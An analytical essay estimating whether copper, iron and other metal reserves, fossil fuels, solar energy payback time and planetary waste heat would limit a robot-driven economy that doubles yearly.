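Robots have assembled other robots for decades. In 1981, the Japanese company Fanuc opened a $38 million factory where robots made robots and worked unattended for one or two shifts out of three. Fanuc planned to employ 100 supervisory staff there. The factory was not an economic success, and Fanuc eventually shut it down. The company tried again in 1998 with a plant where a single two-armed robot, guided by vision and force sensors, assembled smaller robots. Freitas and Merkle describe these robots as effectively self-replicating, but only if someone supplies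 the parts. Assembly from supplied parts is close to the first phase of the NASA plan. Another Japanese company, Yamazaki Mazak, had automated systems that cut components for the same kind of machine tools they were made of. This covers a little of the third phase, but neither company's machines started from ore.

In 2004, people still did most of the more complicated assembly by hand, such as routing bundles of wires and fitting lenses and sensors. They also had to develop and debug each automated line for its particular product. The newer robots on electronics and car-part lines may take over some of the assembly. Designing and building a new plant, installing its machines, getting them to work together and making major repairs still depend heavily on people. Machines can thus do much of the work of hauling and processing ore, cutting parts, making chips and assembling standard products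 in an existing factory, but they can't yet build a new factory on their own.

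## Which metals would run short, and when?

Machines that could build factories would need metal for each one. Copper is the clearest case, because geologists have estimated its supply carefully and Binder considers it the bulk metal most likely to limit economic growth.

### How many times could the copper stock double?

According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, miners have produced about 800 million tons of copper in all of history, and nearly all of it is still in use. The total agrees with USGS data. Flanagan puts production up to 2015 at 600 million tons, and miners have added a little over 20 million tons a year since. The paper probably overstates how much is still in use, since some old copper must be in landfills, but a correction would change little.

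Roughly 4.8 billion tons of copper remain in the ground, including undiscovered deposits, down from about 5 billion in 2015. One of Binder's posts puts identified resources at 2.1 billion tons and another at 1.5 billion. Both figures come from the same USGS assessment, but the larger one includes past production.

If each unit of output keeps needing the same amount of copper, the stock in use has to double whenever the economy does.

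| Doublings | Copper in use (billion tons) | New copper mined (billion tons) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 3.2 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 6.4 | 5.6 |

Today's copper reserves of 980 million tons would cover the first doubling of the stock in use. The second would use up every identified deposit and require some undiscovered ones. The third would need more minable copper than the USGS expects to exist, so the ore would run out after 2.8 doublings, when the stock was about seven times its present size. If a quarter of the copper ever mined were already lost, the present stock would be smaller and the same ore would allow 3.2 doublings.

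The stock could not immediately start doubling every year, because mines now add about 3% to it annually and would have to produce 35 times as much to double it in a year. If mine output doubled every year, it would take about five years to reach that rate, which is why the ore would last into the eighth year.

A robot-run sector that started small could double more times before the ore ran out, about 12 times if it began with a thousandth of the world's copper. It might also need less copper for buildings, since robots don't need plumbing. Flanagan reports that 42% of the copper in US products goes into buildings and only 7% into industrial machinery. But a sector full of motors and power lines could easily use more copper for its size than the present economy does.

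### Poorer ore and the mineralogical barrier

Miners would be digging low-grade ore well before a metal ran out. The average grade of mined copper ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to about 0.5%, according to Binder. Lower grades make copper more expensive to dig and crush but not to smelt, because mills first concentrate ore of any grade to about 30% copper.

Skinner (1979), in *Earth resources*, gave energy figures for both stages. For an ore with 0.7% copper, digging and concentrating took about 77 megajoules (MJ) per kilogram of metal, and smelting and refining took 47. If *G* is the grade in percent, the total is approximately

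E = 54/G + 47.

The next table combines this formula with Binder's estimates of how far the ore grade would fall as the copper stock grew. He assumes that the mining equipment needed per ton of copper rises in inverse proportion to the grade. The last row extends his rule to a grade of 0.1%.

| Copper stock compared with today | Grade of the ore miners have reached | Mining equipment per ton of copper | Energy per kilogram (MJ) |
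|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Same | 0.5% | 1.0× | 155 |
| 2 times | 0.37% | 1.4× | 193 |
| 5 times | 0.25% | 2.0× | 263 |
| 10 times | 0.15% | 3.3× | 407 |
| – | 0.1% | 5.0× | 587 |

The ratios are more reliable than the energy figures, which reflect 1970s methods. Binder elsewhere uses just 37 MJ for a kilogram of copper today. The ratios are also uncertain. Binder cites a study of 34 metals in which halving the ore grade raised energy use by only about 50% when smelting was included, and another that found a steeper rise for mining and milling, because poor ore needs finer grinding.

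The row for ten times today's stock has a worse problem, because it requires 8 billion tons of copper, including what is already in use, and the USGS figures add up to only about 5.6 billion. Binder acknowledges that his extrapolation probably breaks down at that scale.

At around 0.1% copper, the difficulty changes from one of quantity to one of chemical form. In ore, copper forms its own minerals, usually with sulfur, so a mill can crush the rock and separate the copper-bearing grains from the waste. In ordinary rock, individual copper atoms sit inside common silicate minerals, in place of other atoms of similar size and charge. There are no copper grains to separate, so a plant would have to break down the whole mineral chemically.

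Skinner uses lead to explain why ordinary rock contains no such grains. Lead makes up about 0.001% of the crust. Some rocks contain 20 times that concentration and still have no lead minerals, because the lead atoms replace potassium in mica and feldspar. As a rough rule, an element forms its own minerals once it reaches about 0.1% of the rock, but there are many exceptions. Gold often forms them at far lower concentrations, while gallium, which is twice as common as lead, almost never does because it replaces aluminium so readily.

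Skinner called the gap between the two kinds of rock the mineralogical barrier. To estimate its size, he imagined extracting copper from biotite, a dark mica, and based the energy needed on a plan to extract aluminium from clay. Extraction from a rock with 0.1% copper would then take about 5,700 MJ per kilogram of copper, ten times as much as from an ore of the same grade.

That comparison understates the jump, because no large body of ordinary rock is known to be so rich in copper. A typical figure for the upper crust is about 0.003%. At that grade, Skinner's method gives about 188,000 MJ per kilogram, some 320 times the energy needed for the poorest ore. This is within Binder's quoted range of 100 to 1,000 times, and *The Mineralogical Barrier in Space*, an essay on mining the Moon and planets, gives a similar estimate. Meeting today's copper demand from such rock would take about 137 terawatts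 of continuous power, more than seven times the world's present energy use. Even if better methods cut the energy by three-quarters, copper alone would take nearly twice the world's present energy supply.

Nobody has produced copper this way on any scale, so the estimate depends on a long extrapolation from clay. Skinner thought it was, if anything, optimistic. He also didn't know how much copper ordinary rock could contain. If a lot of rock contains just under 0.1% copper, the energy needed to extract it would rise steeply before making the full jump.

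### Iron and the top kilometre of rock

Iron has no such barrier. It makes up 5.8% of the continental crust, according to Skinner, and forms its own minerals in many common rocks. Yet the iron ore that geologists have counted would not last much longer than the copper. *Iron Ore* (Tuck, 2026) lists reserves containing 87 billion tons of iron and resources containing more than 260 billion. Miners produce 1.6 billion tons a year. If the iron in use equals about 35 years of present mining, as the copper in use does, it amounts to 56 billion tons, and the known resources would allow it to double 2.5 times.

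Binder calls iron "geologically unconstrained at any plausible scaling factor". That is fair for the iron in the crust, but not for the listed ore. By the same estimate, a tenfold economy would need about 500 billion tons of new iron, nearly twice the known resources. His figure of 76 years for the life of the reserves is also too high, because it divides the crude ore in the ground by the smaller amount of usable ore that mines ship each year. Dividing the iron content of the reserves by the iron content of the ore shipped each year gives 54 years.

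The important difference is that once the good ore has gone, miners could move to rock with 20% iron, then 10%, with costs rising gradually. Tuck's total for resources is therefore a minimum. Even ordinary rock might be usable. Where its iron forms separate grains, digging and grinding would take about 5 MJ per kilogram of iron, based on Skinner's figures for copper ore. Binder gives 13 MJ for making a kilogram of carbon steel today. Extracting iron from silicate minerals would take more energy. If the chemistry took as much energy as it does for clay, a mineral containing 16% iron would need about 100 MJ per kilogram of iron.

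For an upper limit, we can suppose that machines extract every atom of both metals from the top kilometre of land. Land covers about 150 million square kilometres, so that layer weighs roughly 4 × 10¹⁷ tons.

| | Copper | Iron |
|---|---:|---:|
| In use today (billion tons) | 0.8 | 56 |
| Left in ore (billion tons) | 4.8 | more than 260 |
| Doublings from ore | 2.8 | 2.5 or more |
| Share of ordinary rock | 0.003% | 5.8% |
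| In the top kilometre (trillion tons) | 12 | 23,000 |
| Doublings from the top kilometre | 14 | 19 |

The top kilometre of the crust contains nearly 2,000 times as much iron as copper, but the economy also uses 70 times as much iron, so iron would last only about five doublings longer than copper, or five years if production doubled yearly. No real system would get this far, since it would have to dig up all the land it stood on.

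### Why costlier ore barely slows growth at first

Binder estimated how much more mining equipment each ton of metal would need in economies two, five and ten times the present size. The table below shows his multipliers and how long reserves would last at today's rate of mining. The lifetimes for iron, copper and nickel use 2026 USGS figures. *Nickel* (Stewart, 2026) lists more than 140 million tons of reserves and 3.9 million tons of yearly production. The other three lifetimes are Binder's, from 2025 USGS data. The last column shows when reserves would run out if mining doubled every year.

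| Metal | 2× economy | 5× economy | 10× economy | Years at today's rate | Reserves gone with yearly doubling |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Iron | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 54 | 6th year |
| Aluminium | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 64 | 7th year |
| Copper | 1.4 | 2.0 | 3.3 | 43 | 6th year |
| Nickel | 1.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 | 36 | 6th year |
| Lithium | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.3 | 125 | 7th year |
| Rare earths | 1.7 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 230 | 8th year |

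At today's rate of mining, rare earth reserves would last six times as long as nickel reserves. If mining doubled every year, they would last only two years longer than nickel. The order in which reserves ran out would therefore matter less than what was left to mine afterwards. Iron and aluminium would still be available in gradually poorer rock, but copper and nickel mining would reach a barrier.

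Rare earths have the highest multipliers because of dysprosium, which helps strong magnets keep working when hot. Rare earths occur together in fixed proportions, so miners who want more dysprosium have to mine and process 50 to 100 times its weight in the others, most of which they couldn't use. Iridium, a metal related to platinum, has the same multipliers. Mines produce only seven or eight tons of it a year. One common type of equipment for making hydrogen needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt, so a year's supply would be enough for about 19 gigawatts, though another type needs no iridium.

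These increases hardly affect Binder's growth rate, because mining is a small part of what a growing economy builds. He starts from a rate of 0.788 a year. If copper, nickel, lead and zinc need five times as much mining equipment, the rate falls to 0.780. If they need 20 times as much, it falls to 0.751, and the economy takes 11.1 months to double instead of 10.6. With the multipliers he considers realistic for all metals, the rate falls by about 0.02. Binder therefore concludes that resource limits alone would not prevent an industrial explosion.

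That conclusion holds for the first few doublings, but it can't hold much beyond an economy ten times today's size. The ore would be gone by the time the copper stock reached seven times its present size, and a multiplier of 3.3 would no longer apply to any real mine.

Growth beyond the barrier would depend on the barrier's height. The formula for the steel economy, fitted to Binder's results and extrapolated, suggests that if mining these four metals took 100 times as much equipment, the economy would grow at a rate of about 0.6 per year, doubling every 13 months. If mining took 1,000 times as much equipment, the formula suggests a rate of about 0.2, with a doubling every four years. These estimates leave out the extra energy needed, which would probably be the larger burden.

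### Aluminium, scrap and the seabed

Copper's limit would matter much less if machines could use something else. Aluminium conducts 61% as well as copper through a wire of the same thickness and is a third as dense. An aluminium wire needs about 1.6 times the cross-section to carry the same current, but weighs half as much. Most overhead power lines already use aluminium. Motors and transformers with aluminium windings are about 1.3 times as large and heavy as those with copper, which Binder thinks would be acceptable for most industrial purposes. Flanagan adds other substitutes, such as optical fibre in telecommunications and plastic in water pipes.

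Aluminium also takes about as much energy to produce as the copper it replaces. Binder's figures are 76 MJ for a kilogram of aluminium and 37 MJ for a kilogram of copper, so the half-kilogram of aluminium that replaces a kilogram of copper takes about 38 MJ. As copper ore got poorer, aluminium would become the option that takes less energy. Its usual ore, bauxite, would also run out under repeated doubling, but aluminium makes up 8% of the crust and ordinary clay contains plenty.

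Halving the copper in each unit of output would allow one more doubling of output before the ore ran out. Cutting it by 90% would allow 3.3 doublings, more than finding twice as much ore would. Copper would be hard to replace in some uses, and factories would need substitutes for every scarce metal they depend on. Ferrite magnets can replace rare-earth ones, for example, but they store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy for their size.

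Recycling helps least when growth is fastest. Flanagan reports that scrap supplied about 30% of US copper in 2025, but most of it was factory waste from recently bought metal. Old products supplied 160,000 tons, about 7% of consumption. For nickel, Stewart reports that scrap made up about 60%.

Recycling can recover only as much metal as went into the goods now wearing out. If equipment lasts 20 years and production grows by 3% a year, complete recycling could supply about 55% of the metal for new goods. If production doubles every year, the equipment now wearing out was made when production was a millionth of its present size, so recycling supplies almost none of the metal. Even if machines lasted only two years, recycling them could supply only a quarter of the metal for new ones, and the rest would have to come from mines.

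The deep seabed could add much more nickel than copper. Metal-rich lumps called nodules lie on the seafloor 4 to 6 kilometres down, where vehicles could vacuum them up without drilling or blasting. According to Binder, the best-known field, the Clarion-Clipperton Zone in the Pacific, has about 21 billion tons of nodules containing 230 million tons of copper and 270 million tons of nickel. The nodules are about 1.1% copper, twice as rich as the ore now mined on land. But the whole field holds only ten years' worth of copper at today's rate, and would increase the world's copper stock by less than a tenth.

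Nickel is different because land deposits are small. Stewart cites a USGS estimate of 4.5 billion tons of nickel in seabed deposits worldwide, compared with more than 350 million tons in the usual count of resources. If mining doubled every year, the usual resources would run out in the seventh year, and adding the seabed deposits would postpone this to the eleventh. USGS's *Cobalt* (2026) gives a similar estimate of 5 billion tons for cobalt in nodules. But nobody has shown how to collect such amounts. As of 2025, nobody had mined nodules commercially, mainly because the international rules were unfinished.

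### How long does a mine take to open?

Metal could also run short while plenty remained in the ground, because mines take so long to open. The Golden Standard's *Why Aluminum Was Once Precious*, a newsletter article, cites an S&P Global study of 127 mines that took an average of 15.7 years to go from discovery to commercial production, with a range of six to 32 years. An economy that doubled every year would grow about 53,000-fold in 15.7 years, so a mine that took that long would open far too late to relieve a shortage.

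Most of that time goes into exploration, studies and permits, and construction usually takes only two or three years. Automation might shorten all of these stages. Governments could issue permits quickly if they wanted the metal badly enough, and robots could drill test holes day and night. But the people or machines planning a mine would still have to find the deposit and learn its shape before they dig, and about 70% of the copper in the USGS total is still undiscovered.

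Mining capacity could double every year even if mines took three years to build. Capacity would have to grow eightfold in those three years, so the mines under construction would always need seven times the capacity of the mines in operation. This would require a great deal of equipment and very good forecasts.

It would also be expensive by present standards. The Golden Standard quotes another S&P Global figure, about $22,400 for each ton of yearly copper capacity. Doubling today's copper stock in a single year would take 800 million tons of capacity, so the mines would cost about $18 trillion. Binder counts $34 trillion for all the equipment, buildings and public infrastructure that US industry uses. An economy that could duplicate everything it owned in a year might well afford the mines, but only if it had started building them long before.

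Existing mines could not fill the gap for long. Large mines already work in shifts around the clock, so they have little room for longer hours. Binder treats mines as running 46 hours a week, but that figure comes from a survey of workers' hours. He also reports that US mines operate at 85% of capacity, so using them fully would add less than a fifth to their output.

Ore then has to go through smelters and refineries. Amoah, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *AI's Hidden Mineral Crisis*, expect processing capacity and electrical equipment to limit the growth of data centres more than the minerals in AI chips will. China mines about 1.8 million tons of copper a year but refines 14 million, nearly half the world total. But machines could copy a refinery almost anywhere, unlike an ore body.

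If these delays persisted, growth would slow to the pace at which new mines opened, so the ore would last longer. Opening more mines would end a shortage of this kind, but not one caused by the barrier.

### Would higher prices and new inventions find more?

People have argued for decades over whether to treat minerals as a fixed stock. *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book by Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens, made the best-known case that growth would run into limits. They calculated that the known copper reserves would last 36 years at a constant rate of use, but only 21 if use grew by 4.6% a year. Five times the reserves would last 48 years at the same growth rate. In their computer model of the world economy, doubling the supply of resources let growth continue for a while, until pollution ended it.

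The economist Julian Simon thought this approach misunderstood resources. When a metal becomes scarce, its price rises, and people respond by looking for more, using less or inventing a substitute. In 1980 he bet the biologist Paul Ehrlich and two colleagues that metals would not become more expensive. Ehrlich's side chose copper, chromium, nickel, tin and tungsten, $200 worth of each. By 1990 the world's population had grown by over 800 million, yet all five metals were cheaper after inflation. Ehrlich sent Simon a cheque for $576.07.

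The bet is weaker evidence than its fame suggests, because metal prices swing widely and Ehrlich would have won in many other decades. The growth in copper reserves since 1970 is much better evidence for Simon's view. Arndt and Philibert (2025), writing for the French research institute Ifri, cite that growth in response to predictions that metal shortages will stop the move to clean energy. They also argue that better technology has let miners use poorer ore without using much more energy. The evidence for this is mixed. Binder cites research on Chilean copper mines that found ore grade fell 25% and energy use rose 46% between 2003 and 2013, though higher output may explain some of the rise.

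Skinner described the same split in 1979, between optimists who pointed to two centuries of successful technology and most geologists, who pointed to how metals occur in rock. He sided with the geologists because technology had "never had to face a real, global shortage of any material". *Ore grade, metal production, and energy* (1975), a USGS publication, also objected to counting all the metal in the crust as a resource, because the energy needed for mining and milling sets a lower limit on usable grades.

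For ordinary growth of a few percent a year, the optimists have the better record. Their evidence is much less informative about yearly doubling, because it comes from periods when people had decades to respond. Copper grades took about 125 years to fall from 2% to 0.5%, or roughly 60 years for each halving. On Binder's estimates, the next halving, to 0.25%, would come when the copper stock was five times as large, which would take 2.3 years if the stock doubled every year. To keep up, miners would have to develop, test and build new processes 25 times as fast as before.

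Binder expects AI minds to vastly outnumber human ones within a few doublings, and he thinks new technology would transform production before minerals ran short. Copper mining has room for improvement. Most of its energy goes into crushing and grinding rock, and the chemistry of turning the ore into metal could in theory release energy. Iron and aluminium have less room because the best plants already use only about twice the theoretical minimum energy, a ratio that Binder says has barely changed in decades of engineering effort. More researchers could run many pilot plants at once, but they couldn't make each plant finish its tests instantly.

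If the optimists were completely right and invention made every atom of copper in the top kilometre of land worth extracting, the copper stock could double 14 times instead of about three. The extra 11 doublings would take more than 250 years at the present growth rate of about 3% a year, but only 11 years if the stock doubled every year.

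## Would energy or heat stop growth before the ore ran out?

The world has enough copper ore to double the amount of copper in use about three more times. Getting more copper from ordinary rock would take an enormous amount of energy. Machines would have to get that energy from fuel, which runs out, or from sunlight, which takes land to collect. Nearly all of the energy then turns into heat, which the Earth can lose only by radiating it into space.

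### How much could fuel build?

Unlike copper, oil is gone once someone burns it, and only part of it went into building things. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates that today's factories, roads and machinery took about 500 billion of the 1,572 billion barrels extracted so far. Duplicating them would take another 500 billion, or 700 billion to 1,000 billion counting the fuel that trucks and chemical plants would use in the meantime. About 1,500 billion barrels remain. Binder concludes that oil could not build much more than twice today's stock of buildings and equipment. (His figures would stretch to between two and a half and three times if machines drained every barrel.)

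Natural gas would last longer, because people have used only 16% of it, compared with 51% of the oil. A stock ten times today's would take about 675 trillion of the remaining 790 trillion cubic metres, so Binder puts the limit at roughly eight to ten times. Coal supply sets no comparable limit, because building everything that now exists took the equivalent of about 130 billion tons, and more than 9,600 billion remain. But the remaining coal contains several times as much carbon as the atmosphere, and Binder expects burning it on a large scale to be catastrophic for the climate long before the supply runs low.

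In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) give almost the same figure for gas but about four times as much oil, probably because they count heavy oils and shale that Binder leaves out. That much oil would be enough to build seven to ten times today's stock. But their coal, oil, gas and uranium together hold only about 1,000 years' worth of energy at today's rate of use. If energy use doubled every year, these fuels would run out in the tenth year, or in the seventh if no coal were used. Uranium is the smallest of the four. In present reactors, the known uranium resources could supply all the world's energy for about nine years. Breeder reactors, which get far more energy from each ton, would make it last much longer, but few exist.

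Giving up fossil fuels would slow growth, because solar farms and nuclear plants need more equipment for each unit of energy. Binder calculated the effect for an economy that runs its factories round the clock, reinvests everything and has no construction delays. His solar and nuclear rates use costs projected for 2030.

| Energy source | Growth rate per year | Doubling time in months |
|---|---:|---:|
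| Fossil fuels, present equipment | 0.79 | 11 |
| Fossil fuels, five times the equipment for oil and gas | 0.58 | 14 |
| Nuclear | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar with four-hour batteries | 0.45 | 18 |

Solar power without batteries would allow a rate of 0.68, so most of the slowdown comes from storing electricity. Construction delays would probably hurt nuclear power more than solar, since reactors take years to build. But every rate in the table is well above zero. Losing oil and gas would lengthen the doubling time from under a year to about a year and a half, which would postpone the other limits by a few years.

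### Energy payback time

Energy payback time is the time an energy system needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. Suppose a solar panel takes 100 MJ to build and produces 10 MJ a day. Its payback time is ten days. A field of 1,000 panels produces enough energy for 100 new ones every day. If robots install them immediately, the field grows by 10% a day and doubles in about a week. Even if labour, land and materials are free, it can't grow faster, because the energy to build more panels hasn't been produced yet. If half the power goes to other uses, the doubling time rises to two weeks.

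An energy source with an energy payback time of *T* can't grow at a rate faster than 1/*T*, so its doubling time is at least 0.69*T*. This limit applies to the whole economy if everything in it depends on that source.

Today's solar panels take roughly a year to generate as much energy as was used to make them. Binder also calculated this time for an economy that runs entirely on solar panels, and found that it rises to 1.57 years when the factories and suppliers behind the panels are counted. That limits growth to 0.64 a year, and the economy as a whole grows at only 0.48. The same economy would grow at 1.15 on fossil fuels. (These rates exclude equipment that only human workers need, so the fossil-fuel figure is higher than the one in the table.) Free energy would raise the fossil-fuel rate only to about 1.5, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth.

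### Solar power that lasts one year

Most of the material in a solar panel helps it survive 25 years outdoors. Long-lived equipment is a poor investment in a fast-growing economy, so Binder designed a solar power system to last one year.

The panel is a thin plastic film, like the sheeting farmers spread over soil, which robots would unroll and staple to the ground. It weighs about 100 grams per square metre and contains two layers of perovskite, a type of light-absorbing crystal, each half a thousandth of a millimetre thick. Making a square metre takes about 4 MJ. In a sunny place, it would deliver an average of 40 watts over the day and night, or 3.5 MJ a day, so it would take little more than a day to generate the energy used to make the panel alone.

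Building the equipment to deliver the power takes more energy than building the panels that collect it. With batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line, the energy payback time is 10.4 days. Cables, converters and power lines account for 6.6 of those days, batteries for 2.0 and panels for 1.8. The batteries store energy by turning iron ore into iron and release it by letting the iron rust. They return only about 55% of the energy they take in, but the ore costs almost nothing.

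If the system recovered the energy used to make it in ten days, it could double in a week, ignoring the energy needed to build the factories. That energy matters more when growth is fast. Building an aluminium smelting cell, for example, takes about as much energy as the cell uses in 16 days. That is little over a long working life, but if the system doubled every 13 days, the average cell would be only 19 days old, and building cells would take nearly as much energy as running them.

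| Costs included | Shortest doubling time |
|---|---:|
| The power system itself | 7 days |
| The factories that make it | 13 days |
| Delays in processing and construction | 16 days |

If the factories needed as much equipment as today's, the second figure would be 32 days instead of 13. Binder also tried versions without batteries or long power lines, and added up to 12 days of transport at every step. The shortest doubling time stayed between about ten days and a month.

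Nobody has built such a system. Companies don't yet mass-produce solar panels with two perovskite layers, and the panels would have to survive a year outdoors behind very thin protection. The battery relies on an iron-based catalyst that researchers have tested for only hundreds of hours, while a year has nearly 9,000. This matters less than it seems, because simpler catalysts would lower the battery's efficiency only to about 50%. Binder again relied on Claude to help design the system and to estimate how light its factories could be and how fast robots could build them. His delivery vehicles recover the energy used to build them 19 times faster than today's trucking industry does, partly because they run day and night.

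The 16-day limit also applies only to the power system, and robots, vehicles and chips could well take longer to double. Binder's design therefore shows that energy need not restrict growth to one doubling a year, but it gives no reason to expect the whole economy to double every 16 days.

### What the panels would use up

Binder calculated how much of each element the system would need at four sizes. The first is enough to replace the world's present energy supply, which he puts at 18 terawatts (TW), or 18 trillion watts. The largest, about 6 petawatts (PW), or 6,000 TW, would cover all the land on Earth. The amounts below are in millions of tons.

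| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Resources |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18 | 0.19 or less | – |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 91 | 541 | 6.3 | 90,000 or more |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12 | 74 | 6.0 | – |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 26 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 350 or more |
| Copper | 16 | 88 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 1,500 |
| Lead | 1.1 | 6.1 | 61 | 361 | 95 | 2,000 or more |
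| Zinc | 0.38 | 2.1 | 21 | 125 | 240 | 1,900 |
| Iron | 495 | 2,751 | 27,512 | 163,971 | 87,000 | 260,000 or more |
| Carbon | 67 | 374 | 3,741 | 22,294 | 1,000,000 | 7,500,000 or more |

Nothing runs short at 18 TW. At 100 TW, the system needs more caesium and iodine than known reserves contain. Machines could extract iodine from seawater at a higher cost, and Binder thinks panels without caesium should be possible. At 1 PW, demand for tin and nickel also exceeds reserves, although nickel demand stays within resources. With all land covered, the system would need more than four times the usual estimate of nickel resources, and slightly more copper than all remaining ore contains, including undiscovered deposits. Demand for lead and iron would exceed reserves but not resources.

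The table understates the copper problem because it includes only the power system. Such a system would need 16 million tons of copper to supply today's economy, 2% of the 800 million tons now in use. The motors, wiring and machines that used the electricity would exhaust the copper ore long before the panels did.

The short life of the panels also becomes a problem when growth slows. While the system doubles every few weeks, old panels are a tiny fraction of the total. Once the system had covered the land and stopped growing, all the panels would wear out every year. Machines would then have to recycle almost all the material or find another 5 billion tons of copper annually.

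### How soon would waste heat matter?

Nachtrieb and Smith use a figure of 633 exajoules a year for world energy use, which is an average of 20 TW. The Earth absorbs about 120 PW of sunlight, 6,000 times as much. Six doublings would multiply energy use by 64, to 1.28 PW, or slightly more than 1% of the absorbed sunlight.

To lose extra heat, the Earth has to get warmer. The heat it radiates rises as the fourth power of its temperature in kelvins, which count from absolute zero. If *q* is the added heat as a share of absorbed sunlight, and the average surface temperature starts at 288 kelvins (15 °C), the warming is

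ΔT = 288 × [(1 + q)^(1/4) − 1].

For *q* = 0.01, this gives 0.7 °C. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) uses an equivalent formula and compares it with climate simulations of heavily industrialised regions in 2100. The formula gives 0.36 °C of warming there, while the simulations give 0.44 to 0.54 °C.

The formula's result is too low partly because it omits feedbacks. Warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice exposes darker land and sea. Climate scientists' central estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds about 3.9 watts per square metre and eventually warms the Earth by 3 °C. Heat equal to 1% of absorbed sunlight is 2.4 watts per square metre, which at the same ratio would cause about 1.8 °C of warming. The next table applies both methods to energy from fuel or nuclear reactors.

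| Doublings | Energy use | Share of absorbed sunlight | Warming without feedbacks | Warming with feedbacks |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 20 TW | 0.02% | 0.01 °C | 0.03 °C |
| 6 | 1.3 PW | 1.1% | 0.8 °C | 1.9 °C |
| 7 | 2.6 PW | 2.1% | 1.5 °C | 3.8 °C |
| 8 | 5.1 PW | 4.2% | 3.0 °C | 7.7 °C |
| 9 | 10 PW | 8.5% | 5.9 °C | 15 °C |

This warming would add to the warming from greenhouse gases. The larger figures, which include feedbacks, are only a rough guide, because nobody knows whether the ratio would hold so far outside the range scientists usually study.

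The oceans would delay the warming. If the heat at first reached only the top 70 metres of water, and energy use doubled every year, the warming so far would always be a little under a quarter of what the current rate of energy use would eventually cause. The warming in each row of the table would therefore arrive about two years late. Land would warm faster than this average, and much of the remaining warming would follow even if energy use stopped growing.

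Heat would not prevent people from becoming much richer. Ten times today's output would take about 200 TW at present efficiency, which would eventually cause about 0.3 °C of warming. Freitas (1999), in *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, suggests that machines could release at most about 1 PW of heat on Earth without seriously disturbing the climate. Shared among ten billion people, that is 100 kilowatts each, or 40 times today's average. But a system that doubled its energy use every year, starting from today's level, would pass Freitas's limit in its sixth year.

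Other published estimates mostly use slower growth or higher temperatures. Balbi and Lingam consider a rise of 6 °C, which some ecological models suggest could cause a worldwide collapse of biodiversity, and one of 42 °C, at which the Earth might begin to lose its oceans. By their formula, these rises would take about nine and twelve doublings. At 1% growth a year, a doubling takes 70 years, which fits their conclusion that an Earth-like planet would become uninhabitable in less than 1,000 years. With a doubling every year, the two rises would take about nine and twelve years, plus the delay from the oceans.

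Nachtrieb and Smith calculate when waste heat would bring the Earth's surface to 100 °C, which they call the Kelvin limit. They get 67 years if energy use grows by 15% a year, the recent growth rate of AI's electricity use. Their result corresponds to a starting temperature of about −18 °C, the Earth's temperature without a greenhouse effect. Starting from 15 °C shortens the time to 62 years. A larger problem is that they apply the 15% rate to all energy use from the first year, although AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. At 15% a year, AI would need about 40 years to match the world's present energy use.

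*The Kelvin Limit* (2026), a blog post about the paper, calls 67 years an upper bound because Earth would become too hot for people to live on long before it reached 100 °C. That is a good reason to choose a lower temperature, but 67 years could still be too short if most energy use grows more slowly than AI's.

### Do solar panels avoid the heat problem?

Burning coal or splitting uranium releases energy that would otherwise have stayed in the ground, while sunlight reaches the Earth whether or not anyone collects it. Bare soil absorbs most of the sunlight that falls on it and warms up. A solar panel warms up too, but turns part of the energy into electricity, which becomes heat wherever someone uses it. Panels therefore add heat to the planet only by absorbing light that the soil would have reflected back towards space.

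Balbi and Lingam find that with perfect panels, which reflect nothing and convert all the light they absorb, the added heat would be 30% of the power produced, because the Earth now reflects about 30% of the sunlight that reaches it. They describe this as a lower bound, since real panels convert much less. Binder's panels would receive about 200 watts per square metre and deliver 40 as electricity. If they reflected 10% of the light and lay on desert that had reflected 30%, they would absorb 40 watts per square metre more than the bare ground did, as much as they deliver in electricity. On darker ground that had reflected 15%, they would absorb only 10 watts more. A nuclear plant releases about three watts of heat for each watt of electricity it supplies, including the heat released where the electricity is used.

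Solar power thus has an advantage, but it doesn't remove the limit. If land reflected 20% of sunlight on average, covering all of it with these panels would add about 3 PW of heat. That would eventually warm the Earth by about 1.8 °C without feedbacks and 4.5 °C with them. The true figures would be somewhat lower, because clouds and air intercept some of the light the ground reflects. Collecting sunlight in space and beaming it down would save land, but all of that energy would add to the Earth's heat.

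Machines might also block some sunlight. A shade in space that blocked 1% of it would offset the heat from about six doublings. After ten doublings, the shade would have to block 17%. Freitas rejects sunshades because they would devastate photosynthesis or the climate, but this objection is more convincing for a 17% shade than for a 1% shade.

### Heat limits the rate of production

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, examined how heat would affect the fastest kind of self-replication anyone has proposed. He imagined microscopic robots that turn living things into more robots, a scenario often called grey goo. If each robot could copy itself in 100 seconds and nothing else slowed them down, a single robot and its copies could convert everything alive in about two hours.

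The robots would also release about 100 MJ of heat for each kilogram they built. Freitas calculated that the process would take about 20 months if warming were held to about 4 °C. Faster robots would be hotter and so easier to detect, which he considered an important safeguard.

In his calculation, a heat limit also changes growth from exponential to linear. Once the robots reach the limit, they can use only a fixed amount of energy per second, so they can build only a fixed number of new robots per second. Each doubling then takes twice as long as the one before. In one of his examples, the robots reach the limit when their mass is 0.001% of the mass of living things. The last 17 doublings take about seven months, instead of the half hour they would have taken at full speed.

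A heat limit would likewise hold factories to steady production instead of exponential growth, but they would still use ore. An economy 64 times the size of today's, needing as much copper per unit of output, would mine about 1.5 billion tons a year. Even if all 4.8 billion tons of copper ore were still in the ground, it would last just over three years.

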